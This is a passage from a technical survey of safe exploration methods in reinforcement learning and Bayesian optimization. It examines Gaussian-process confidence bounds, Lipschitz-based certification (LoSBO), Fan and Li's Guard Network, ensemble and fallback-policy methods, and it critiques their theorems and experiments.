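$$\|f\|_k=\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\alpha_j\,k(x_i,x_j)}.$$

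Functions of this form and their limits make up the kernel's *reproducing kernel Hilbert space* (RKHS). A single bump of height 1 has norm 1. With the kernel from the example, a function that falls from 1 to −1 within a distance of 0.5 has a norm of at least 4.1, and one that does so within 0.25 has a norm of at least 8.1. If the designer knows that the norm is at most $B=2$, the function can fall from 1 to −1 only over a distance of at least 1.18.

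The multiplier in SafeMDP's theorem depends on this bound:

$$w_t=\sqrt{2B^2+300\,\gamma_t\ln^3(t/\delta)},$$

where $\gamma_t$ is the most information that $t$ readings can provide about $f$. For the example, with a permitted failure probability of 1 per cent, the multiplier is more than 300 after one reading. The lower bound even at position 0, where the agent has just read a 1, would then be about −30. The agent could never leave its seed. With 1,000 reachable states and an accuracy of 0.1, the theorem's limit on the number of readings is more than ten trillion.

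Later mathematics has produced much tighter intervals. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, recommend a multiplier that the agent can compute from its own measurements. For normal noise of known variance it is

$$w_t=B+\sqrt{\ln\det\!\big(I+K_t/\sigma_n^2\big)+2\ln(1/\delta)}.$$

(One of the printed forms omits a square root on the determinant.) The table shows how far the agent could go in the example after its first reading.

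| Choice of multiplier | Standard deviations | Certified up to |
|---|---|---|
| SafeMDP's theorem | more than 300 | nowhere |
| Newer formula, $B=10$ | 13.7 | nowhere |
| Newer formula, $B=2$ | 5.7 | 0.14 |
| Two standard deviations | 2 | 0.46 |
| SafeMDP's experiment | 1.41 | 0.63 |

The SafeMDP experiments therefore used intervals more than 200 times narrower than the theorem requires. If the GP is exactly right, the true safety value at any one position falls below an interval of 1.41 standard deviations about 8 per cent of the time. Turchetta and colleagues acknowledge that their choice aims at safety in each round separately, not over the whole run.

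A designer can avoid the norm by assuming that the safety function is a random draw from the GP. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2020) makes this assumption and obtains a multiplier that grows only with the logarithm of the number of positions and readings. With 1,000 positions, the multiplier is 5.3 after one reading. But the terrain around a rover is one fixed landscape, not a random draw from a GP. The guarantee covers an average over landscapes drawn from the GP, and is only as good as the kernel that describes them.

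The kernel matters whichever assumption the designer makes. Suppose the length scale in the example is 1 but the designer believes it is 2. After the first reading, the two-standard-deviation rule certifies positions up to 0.92 as safe, instead of up to 0.46. Under the correct kernel, the probability that position 0.92 is unsafe is about 20 per cent, not the 2 per cent the designer expects.

### What happens with the intervals used in practice

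Fiedler and colleagues reported that every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants they knew of had replaced the theoretical multiplier with a convenient number, typically 2, 3 or 4. They tested the consequences on 100 randomly generated functions of one variable, each with a norm of 10.

In the first test, they gave the GP 100 noisy readings of each function and checked whether the function stayed within two standard deviations of the GP's mean everywhere. They repeated this 10,000 times for each function. On average, the function left the band in 2,727 of the 10,000 repetitions, but the number varied greatly between functions. According to their description, the readings came from only a quarter of the range over which they checked the band, which probably increased the number of failures.

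They then ran SafeOpt itself 10,000 times per function, for 20 rounds each time. The permitted failure probability for the newer formula was 1 per cent. The performance column shows how far the final setting had climbed from the safety threshold towards the true maximum.

| Method | Runs that never got started | Runs with a violation | Same, for the worst function | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
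| Two standard deviations | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| Newer formula, bound too low ($B=2.5$) | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| Newer formula, correct bound ($B=10$) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Newer formula, cautious bound ($B=20$) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.9% |

Two standard deviations worked for most functions, which helps explain why engineers have reported success with such rules. However, a patient or a robot faces only one function, and on the worst of the hundred functions, more than a quarter of the runs broke the limit. The newer formula with the correct bound produced no violations, but nearly a third of the runs never got started.

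The designer also has to know the bound. If it is a quarter of the correct value, the worst function breaks the limit in 13 per cent of runs instead of the permitted 1 per cent. If it is twice as high as necessary, two-thirds of the runs never start. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the mathematical descriptions of the norm and found none that would let an engineer derive a bound from realistic knowledge of a system. The designer cannot adjust the multiplier by trial and error either, because the errors are the accidents that the algorithm is supposed to prevent.

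### Proposed repairs

LoSBO, the last method in the table, is Fiedler and colleagues' answer. It takes the GP out of the safety decision altogether. The designer supplies a maximum slope $L$ and a maximum measurement error $E$, and after a reading $y$ at position $x$ the algorithm certifies every position $x'$ with

$$y-E-L\,d(x,x')\ge h.$$

The true value at $x$ is at least $y-E$, and over the distance $d(x,x')$ it can fall by at most $L\,d(x,x')$. A reading of 1 with $E=0.2$ and $L=2$ therefore certifies positions up to 0.4 away as safe. If $L$ and $E$ are correct, certified positions are certain to be safe, not just likely to be. The algorithm still uses the GP to choose which certified position to try next, so a bad kernel can make exploration inefficient but not unsafe.

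An engineer is more likely to know how fast a temperature or a slope can change than to know an RKHS norm. But the experiments make LoSBO look somewhat better than it would in practice, because Fiedler and colleagues calculated $L$ from the true function and added 10 per cent. A real user would have to get $L$ another way, and estimating it from data would require measurements that must already be safe. Normally distributed noise has no maximum, so for many sensors $E$ can only be an approximation. Unlike SafeOpt, LoSBO has no proof that it will eventually find the best reachable setting. LoSBO's rule could in principle replace SafeMDP's first step, because the search for a way back needs only a set of certified states.

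Another fix is to accept some safety violations. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) introduces a method that makes no assumptions about the safety function and keeps the rate of violations at a level the user chooses, which can be small but not zero. The method suits tasks where a failed trial costs money, but not those where the first failure destroys the robot.

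*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) keeps the norm but estimates it from data, deliberately erring on the high side, and proves a safety theorem for the resulting algorithm. The designer no longer has to guess the norm, but the method still needs assumptions, because measurements alone cannot rule out a narrow drop in safety between the measured points.

The original problem remains open. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that nobody can currently ensure the safety of SafeOpt-type algorithms in practice if that safety depends on a numerical bound on the norm. Shinde and colleagues' 2026 method still assumes such a bound, and uses the same number as its Lipschitz constant. An engineer who wants a guarantee today is better off with a slope limit that a specialist in the system can defend. Intervals of two or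 three standard deviations are a sensible precaution, but they come without a proof of safety.

The number of dimensions is a separate obstacle. SafeOpt and its relatives check a grid of positions, which Fiedler and colleagues consider impractical beyond about three dimensions. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes* (2024) reduces the computation by looking for expanders only near the boundary of the safe set. Fiedler and colleagues also propose a grid-free version of LoSBO that searches inside the balls certified as safe from its measurements. Moderately more dimensions are then feasible, but a simulated ant's 32 state coordinates are still far too many for a method that has to certify its surroundings piece by piece.

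## Steering a deep policy with a Gaussian-process estimate

The half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, has 17 state coordinates and six motors, so no algorithm can certify its states one by one. In 2019, Fan and Li used a Gaussian process to estimate whether an action improves the robot's prospects of staying safe, rather than to map out a safe set. Training pushes the policy towards actions for which a pessimistic version of that estimate is not negative. Fan and Li claim provable stability certificates for the resulting policies, but their own formulas do not support them. The robot did fall less often in their experiments.

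### The Guard Network and its GP

The method extends DDPG, the algorithm that Dalal and colleagues combined with their safety layer. To DDPG's critic $Q$, which predicts return, Fan and Li add a second critic, the *Guard Network* $G$. It predicts the total future cost with a minus sign in front, so higher values are safer and zero is the best possible. Writing $c\ge0$ for the cost of a step (they use the opposite sign), the network minimises

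$$\big(G(s,a)-y\big)^2,\qquad y=-c(s,a)+G(s',\pi(s')).$$

(The printed loss squares only $y$, which must be a misprint.) After each step, the algorithm compares the network's output before and after:

$$\hat g(s,a)=G(s',\pi(s'))-G(s,a).$$

A positive difference means less cost remains than before. Fan and Li treat $G$ as a Lyapunov function because, if it keeps rising towards zero, the system should settle in a safe state. The GP uses each $\hat g$ as a noisy reading at $(s,a)$. It then predicts the difference for actions the agent has not tried, with a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. The pessimistic estimate is the lower bound $l(s,a)=\mu(s,a)-w\,\sigma(s,a)$.

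Early in training the Guard Network's outputs are nearly arbitrary, so the algorithm filters them. It accepts a reading only if the difference is within a chosen tolerance of $c$ or $-c$. For a step with a cost of 0.5 and a tolerance of 0.1, it accepts differences between 0.4 and 0.6 or between −0.6 and −0.4. Fan and Li also leave out readings close to zero, because too many can make the agent overcautious.

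After every iteration the algorithm refits the kernel's settings and prunes the data to a fixed number of points. To find the most redundant point, it asks how uncertain the GP would be about each stored point $z_i$ if it knew the values at all the others exactly:

$$\varphi_i=k(z_i,z_i)-\mathbf k_i^\top K_{-i}^{-1}\mathbf k_i,$$

where $K_{-i}$ holds the covariances among the other points and $\mathbf k_i$ their covariances with $z_i$. With points at 0, 0.1 and 3 and a length scale of 1, the values are about 0.01, 0.01 and 1, so one of the two neighbours should go. The published pseudocode instead removes the point with the lowest diagonal entry of the full inverse matrix $K^{-1}$. That entry equals $1/\varphi_i$, so the pseudocode, taken literally, deletes the isolated point at 3. The experiments may have used the correct rule.

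Fan and Li would like to maximise $Q(s,a)$ subject to $l(s,a)\ge0$. Since they cannot solve that problem directly, they maximise

$$Q(s,a)-M\max\big(0,-l(s,a)\big)+\exp\!\big(-l(s,a)^2\big).$$

The middle term penalises a negative lower bound with a weight $M$ that the designer chooses. The last term is an exploration bonus that peaks at 1 when $l=0$. An action with $l=0$ only just passes the test, so it is as uncertain as the constraint allows and should give the GP the most information.

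### Faster learning and fewer falls

Fan and Li compared their method with plain DDPG on two simulated tasks. In the first, a motor had to swing a pendulum upright and balance it. They counted each pass through the pendulum's lowest point as a catastrophe. With the GP, the policy had no catastrophes during training and matched DDPG's final performance after about 40,000 steps, whereas DDPG needed 500,000.

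The second task was to make the half-cheetah run as fast as possible without falling, with the square of its body rotation as the cost. Fan and Li limited the GP to 2,000 points and started it with a safe run of 1,000 steps, which they also gave to plain DDPG. Their method reached the baseline return of about 4,977 after roughly 50,000 steps instead of 700,000, with fewer falls along the way. It also did better in the same computing time, despite having to update the GP.

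Fan and Li also compared the method with a version whose GP stayed fixed after the start. Both performed similarly at first, but the fixed version later began to earn less reward and fall more often. They conclude that the GP must be updated as the policy changes.

These differences are large, but plain DDPG is a weak baseline for a claim about safety. On the half-cheetah it had no information about the safety cost. An agent trained on the reward minus a weighted cost, or one that maximised $Q+\lambda G$ without a GP, would have been a better comparison. Either could have shown whether the GP itself helped or whether any use of the cost signal would have produced similar results.

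The pendulum is even less informative, because its safety cost is its reward with the sign changed. The Guard Network learns much the same thing as the ordinary critic, and safety never conflicts with the task. The count of zero catastrophes is also puzzling, because Fan and Li say that the motor is too weak to lift the pendulum directly, so a pendulum that starts near the bottom has to swing through the lowest point to build up speed. The count can be zero only if every run started high enough or the first swings were left out.

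On the half-cheetah, the starting run may explain much of the speed. In an appendix, Fan and Li compare two starting runs, with returns of 2,438 and 4,985. The better run already slightly exceeds the baseline that the agent is supposed to reach. Training stayed safe with both, and the better run led to better and more consistent policies.

### A condition that every action meets

The largest problem is in the constraint itself. By definition, $G(s,a)$ is the cost of the current step plus all the cost that follows, with a minus sign. If the Guard Network were exact and the outcome of each action certain, the difference would be

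$$G(s',\pi(s'))-G(s,a)=c(s,a)\ge0$$

for every action and every policy. Suppose an action makes the robot stumble, at a cost of 1, and then fall, at a further cost of 100. $G$ is −101 before the step and −100 after it, so the difference is +1 and the action passes. The fall doesn't count against the action because $G(s,a)$ already includes it. A perfect GP trained on a perfect Guard Network would therefore rule nothing out.

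A discount factor would make the condition meaningful. The condition would then require $(1-\gamma)$ times the expected future cost to be no more than the present cost, so that future costs are on average no higher than the present one. But Fan and Li define $G$ without discounting.

Without discounting, the GP estimates the cost of the current step, which the agent already measures. It makes this estimate from the outputs of a neural network, whose errors are not the independent noise that GP theory assumes. The filter doesn't solve this problem, because it accepts readings near $-c$, which are wrong by about $2c$, as well as readings near $c$, which are roughly right.

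One plausible reason the robot fell less is that the GP term penalises unfamiliar actions. Far from its data, the GP predicts a difference near zero with a large uncertainty, so the lower bound is negative and the penalty applies. Among familiar actions, the bonus slightly favours those with a low cost. Together, the penalty and bonus would keep the policy close to what it has already done safely, beginning with the starting run. This would also explain the fixed GP's poor results, since only the starting run would ever count as familiar.

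In practice, the constraint is also a penalty. With $M=10$, an action with a lower bound of −0.2 loses 2 units of value, and the agent still takes it if it brings 3 more units of return. Because the penalty applies only to the shortfall, a large enough $M$ could enforce the condition exactly, but like any large weight, it would make learning noisier.

Only a theorem about the GP remains of the stability guarantee. If the true difference is smooth enough and the errors in the readings are independent and bounded, the GP's interval contains the true difference with high probability. Even this guarantee is approximate, because Fan and Li set the interval's multiplier to 2 for the pendulum and estimated it from data for the half-cheetah. The guarantee does not extend to the policy, because a rising $G$ does not limit the total cost or the number of falls.

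### GPs that model the dynamics

A GP can instead learn how the robot moves. It is then fitted to measured states rather than to a network's evaluations of them, and the algorithm can test a policy on the model before running it on the robot.

*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) starts from a rough physical model and uses a GP to learn the model's errors. It also uses a Lyapunov function $v$, which is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere, and holds $v$ fixed while checking whether a policy lowers it for every movement that is plausible under the GP. A bad policy can fail this check, whereas Fan and Li recompute $G$ for whatever policy they have, so $G$ rises by construction.

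The algorithm runs the check on a grid of states. Suppose $v$ is 1.0 at some grid point, and the GP predicts 0.8 after the next step, give or take 0.1. In the worst case $v$ falls to 0.9, a decrease of 0.1. The decrease must exceed a margin that accounts for the states between grid points, so the policy passes there if the margin is 0.05 and fails if it is 0.15. If every grid point with $v$ below some level passes, then with high probability the system never leaves that region and eventually reaches the goal.

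Berkenkamp and colleagues also train their policy with a penalty for violating the condition, and set its weight to 1. This doesn't compromise safety because they check the condition after training, a step that Fan and Li's method lacks. The agent collects data only inside the region that passed the check, and if the new policy's region is smaller, the agent can return to the old policy.

In the experiment, the physical model of a pendulum had too low a mass and no friction. The algorithm improved a small neural-network policy and enlarged its safe region with 50 measurements, and the pendulum never fell. Berkenkamp and colleagues used a multiplier of 2 here as well, so the guarantee held for each state separately, not for all states at once. The method also needs a starting policy that is stable near the goal. Its grid limits it to small systems. With 100 values per coordinate, a pendulum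 needs 10,000 grid points and a half-cheetah needs $10^{34}$.

Polymenakos, Abate and Roberts (2017), in *Safe Policy Search Using Gaussian Process Models*, avoid the grid by predicting whole runs. Their GP gives a normal distribution for the next state, and they approximate each later state by a normal distribution too. Multiplying the probabilities of being safe at each step gives an estimate $P_{\text{safe}}$ for the run. The algorithm maximises

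$$J(\pi)+\xi\,P_{\text{safe}}(\pi)$$

and then checks the result. If $P_{\text{safe}}$ is below a threshold such as 0.9, it raises $\xi$ and optimises again without touching the real system. If the policy is safer than necessary, it runs the policy and lowers $\xi$ for the next round.

In one test, a car had to cross a junction without hitting another. The table gives the totals over 48 training runs.

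| Method | Collisions | Trials on the system | Task cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive weight with check | 30 | 526 | 8.89 |
| Fixed weight 1 | 614 | 720 | 5.06 |
| Fixed weight 10 | 32 | 720 | 9.87 |
| Fixed weight 20 | 81 | 720 | 9.96 |

The adaptive method had a collision in 5.7 per cent of trials, within the permitted 10 per cent. The best fixed weight had slightly fewer collisions, at 4.4 per cent, but performed worse on the task, and a designer would have had to find it first. On a swimming robot with eight state coordinates, the adaptive method broke its limit in one trial out of ten on average, exactly the permitted rate. The check depends on the accuracy of the GP, and it was not applied during the swimmer's first ten training runs, which used random actions.

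In *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019) present a controller that replans at every step. Each plan must stay within the constraints for all plausible dynamics and end in a set of states known to be safe, so a safe action is always available. They tested the controller on a simulated pendulum and a cart balancing a pole. In *ActSafe*, As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024) object that such methods take too much computation to run in real time and do not guarantee a good final policy.

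### The cost of more data and more dimensions

An exact GP stores the covariance between every pair of readings and must invert the resulting matrix. For Fan and Li's 2,000 points, the matrix has 4 million entries. Keeping all 50,000 steps of half-cheetah experience would require 2.5 billion entries, or about 20 gigabytes, and a million steps would require 8 terabytes. Inversion time grows with the cube of the number of readings, so inverting the 50,000-step matrix would take more than 15,000 times as long as inverting the 2,000-point one.

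More dimensions also make each reading less useful. The effect can be seen with two points that differ by 0.5 in every coordinate, under a squared-exponential kernel of length scale 1. With the pendulum's angle, speed and torque as coordinates, the correlation between the points is 0.69, so a reading at one is quite informative about the other. The half-cheetah has 23 coordinates, counting its motors, and the correlation is 0.06, so a reading at one point lowers the uncertainty at the other by less than 0.2 per cent. A longer length scale would make each reading informative over a greater distance, but is justified only if the function is that smooth.

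Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025), in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, prove safety for a related kernel method in systems with random disturbances, and their theorem shows the same problem. If the method tries $N$ different controls, it has to repeat each one about

$$N^{(2\nu+n)/(2\nu-n)}$$

times, leaving out constants and logarithms, where $n$ is the number of state coordinates and $\nu$ measures how smooth the dynamics are. For 100 controls and $\nu=10$, two coordinates require about 280 repetitions of each control, and 17 coordinates require more than $10^{24}$. Greater smoothness reduces the number, but their experiments cover only an object moving in a plane.

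### Cheaper estimates

A *sparse* GP summarises its data with a small number of representative points. Tonini, Rastegarpour and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning*, tested this on a simulated system of three connected water tanks. They start from a known linear model and let a GP learn the rest. At each step the controller looks for valve settings that make a Lyapunov function $V$ fall fast enough even in the worst case the GP allows. If it finds none, it relaxes the condition. It minimises

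$$\|u-u_{\text{lin}}\|^2+\rho s\quad\text{subject to}\quad\text{worst-case rate of change of }V+\lambda V\le s,\quad s\ge0,$$

where $u_{\text{lin}}$ is the action of an ordinary stabilising controller and $\rho$ is a weight chosen in advance.

This softens the constraint much as Fan and Li do. Tonini and colleagues' theorem applies only when the slack $s$ is zero, although they write elsewhere that the controller keeps the system in its safe region almost surely. Their version has the practical advantage that the controller computes $s$ at every step, so an operator can see when the guarantee no longer holds.

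The exact GP took 66.5 seconds and the sparse GP, with 20 representative points, took 0.028 seconds, for a controller that acts once a second. The sparse GP's typical error was about 10 per cent larger. The comparison exaggerates how long exact inference takes. With 200 readings, the matrix has only 40,000 entries and a computer can invert it in a fraction of a second, so most of the time must have gone on something else, such as fitting the kernel.

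The water levels stayed within their limits throughout five rounds of exploration, and a simpler system stayed within its limits for twelve. But the GP's intervals were often much too narrow. On the simpler system, the 95 per cent intervals contained the true value at only 37 per cent of test points in the first three rounds. Valid intervals alone therefore cannot explain the lack of violations.

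Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, give up the GP altogether. Their algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP, estimates safety on a grid by averaging the readings taken within a distance $b$ of each square. It stores a few running sums per square, so a new reading changes only the sums nearby, and an update takes the same time however much data the agent has. If $N$ readings lie within reach of a square and all count equally, the estimate is within

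$$Lb+\frac{\sigma_n}{N}\sqrt{2(1+N)\,\ln\frac{2|\mathcal S|\sqrt{1+N}}{\delta}}$$

of the truth with high probability, where $L$ is the most that safety can change per square, $\sigma_n$ describes the noise, $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of squares and $\delta$ is the permitted failure probability. With the settings from their Mars experiment, the error bound is 0.35 after one reading, 0.15 after ten and 0.10 after a hundred. It never falls below $Lb=0.08$, because the average always mixes in neighbouring squares.

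They compared the algorithm with SNO-MDP, the 2020 GP method of Wachi and Sui, on a map of Mars with 40 by 40 squares.

| | CoLSafe-MDP | SNO-MDP |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent exploring | 0.79 s | 10.73 s |
| Time spent collecting reward | 35.04 s | 75.85 s |
| Mean reward of the final policy | 0.981 | 0.567 |
| Safety violations | 0 | 1 |
| Reported number of certified states | 1,979 | 674 |

The new method is clearly faster, but the last row cannot be right as it stands. The map has only 1,600 squares, about a sixth of them unsafe, so the claim that the method certifies nearly three times as many safe states needs a correction or an explanation. Murali and colleagues also took their value of $L$ from an experiment on artificial maps, so the run without violations does not show that a designer could choose $L$ reliably for new terrain.

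CoLSafe-MDP needs more iterations than the GP method, which matters if driving takes more resources than computing. It also assumes the agent knows exactly where each action leads. It doesn't address the difficulty of high-dimensional state spaces, because it keeps sums for every state.

### Ensembles and pessimistic planning

For larger systems, researchers have mostly replaced the GP with an *ensemble*, several neural networks trained to predict the same thing. Their predictions tend to differ more where training data is scarce, so the size of the difference serves as a measure of uncertainty. Training time grows roughly in proportion to the amount of data, and the networks can learn which features of a camera image matter.

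ActSafe, the method of As and colleagues, uses the uncertainty in two opposite ways. In its first phase it ignores the reward and looks for the policy that would visit the most uncertain situations, subject to

$$\max_{f}\,J_C(\pi,f)\le d,$$

where $f$ ranges over all the plausible models of the dynamics. Suppose five models predict expected costs of 18, 19, 20, 22 and 31 for a policy, and the limit is 25. The average is 22, but ActSafe rejects the policy because of the 31. As data accumulate and the models converge, more policies pass. In the second phase the agent maximises reward under the same constraint.

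Yarden As and colleagues prove that a version of ActSafe with suitable GP models is safe in every episode with high probability and finds a nearly optimal policy among those it can reach. They present this as the first such result for model-based learning with continuous states and actions. The guarantee requires a safe starting policy and known bounds on smoothness. It also allows for a very large number of episodes, which grows at least 64-fold when the episode length doubles.

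With GPs, ActSafe learned to control a pendulum and a cart with a pole in ten episodes each without incurring any cost. A version that planned with the average prediction did incur costs, so pessimism helped avoid them, but it also reduced the final reward.

For robots that see through a camera, As and colleagues switched to an ensemble of networks. On Safety Gym tasks, their agent broke the limit far less than CPO and two recent methods for camera images, with a slightly lower return than the best of them. But violations did not count during its first 200,000 steps, less than 5 per cent of the data, because networks with random weights cannot predict what is dangerous. A robot could complete this phase under supervision or in a simulator, but could not skip it. The theorem also can't be shown to apply, since nothing ensures that one of the networks is right, and all of them could make the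 same wrong prediction if they have missed the same danger.

### Falling back on a known safe policy

Wendl and colleagues criticise the separate exploration phase because an agent may perform arbitrarily badly during it. Their method, SOOPER, pursues the task from the beginning and keeps a cautious policy $\hat\pi$ in reserve. Before each action, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of what would follow if the agent took the action and then handed over to $\hat\pi$. The agent takes the action only if

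$$\sum_{k<t}\gamma^k c_k+\gamma^t\,\bar Q_C(s_t,a_t)<d.$$

Suppose the cost limit is 25, the agent has accumulated a cost of 10, and there is no discounting. If the estimated future cost $\bar Q_C$ is 12, the total is 22 and the agent goes ahead. If $\bar Q_C$ is 16, the total is 26 and $\hat\pi$ takes over. The estimate includes an extra cost for uncertainty in the dynamics model, so the agent hands over control early at first and waits longer as the model improves.

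The new policy trains inside the learned model, where a simulated run ends as soon as $\hat\pi$ would take over. The agent then receives a cautious estimate of the reward that $\hat\pi$ would earn from that point, so it learns to avoid a handover whenever it can earn more by itself. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can train the policy because the simulated task includes the constraint.

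Wendl and colleagues prove that the limit holds in every episode with high probability and that the average loss of reward during learning shrinks towards zero. The proof requires a very safe reserve policy, whose expected cost from every state is no higher than that of the best policy for the whole problem. The extra cost that the theorem adds for uncertainty is also very large. With a discount factor of 0.99, 17 state coordinates, a multiplier of 2, noise of 0.1, and costs and kernel values of at most 1, the weight on uncertainty is about 10,000. An uncertainty of just 0.01 would then add 100 to the cost of each step and trigger the handover at once.

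In practice, Wendl and colleagues use an ensemble. They trained reserve policies in simulators with the wrong dynamics and then continued on the correct ones. SOOPER stayed within the limit on all five tasks, and its return matched or exceeded that of every other method that did. It also worked with a reserve policy trained only on 2 million recorded steps, and on a task with camera images.

Wendl and colleagues then trained a real remote-controlled car, which had to drive round three tyres to a goal and chose an action 60 times a second. The reserve policy came from a simple physical simulator. In five repetitions, the car roughly doubled its reward and kept its measured average cost within the limit throughout training. Fan and Li tested their method only in simulation. Wendl and colleagues list two unsolved problems: strict limits on particular states, and learning without resetting the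 robot after each episode.
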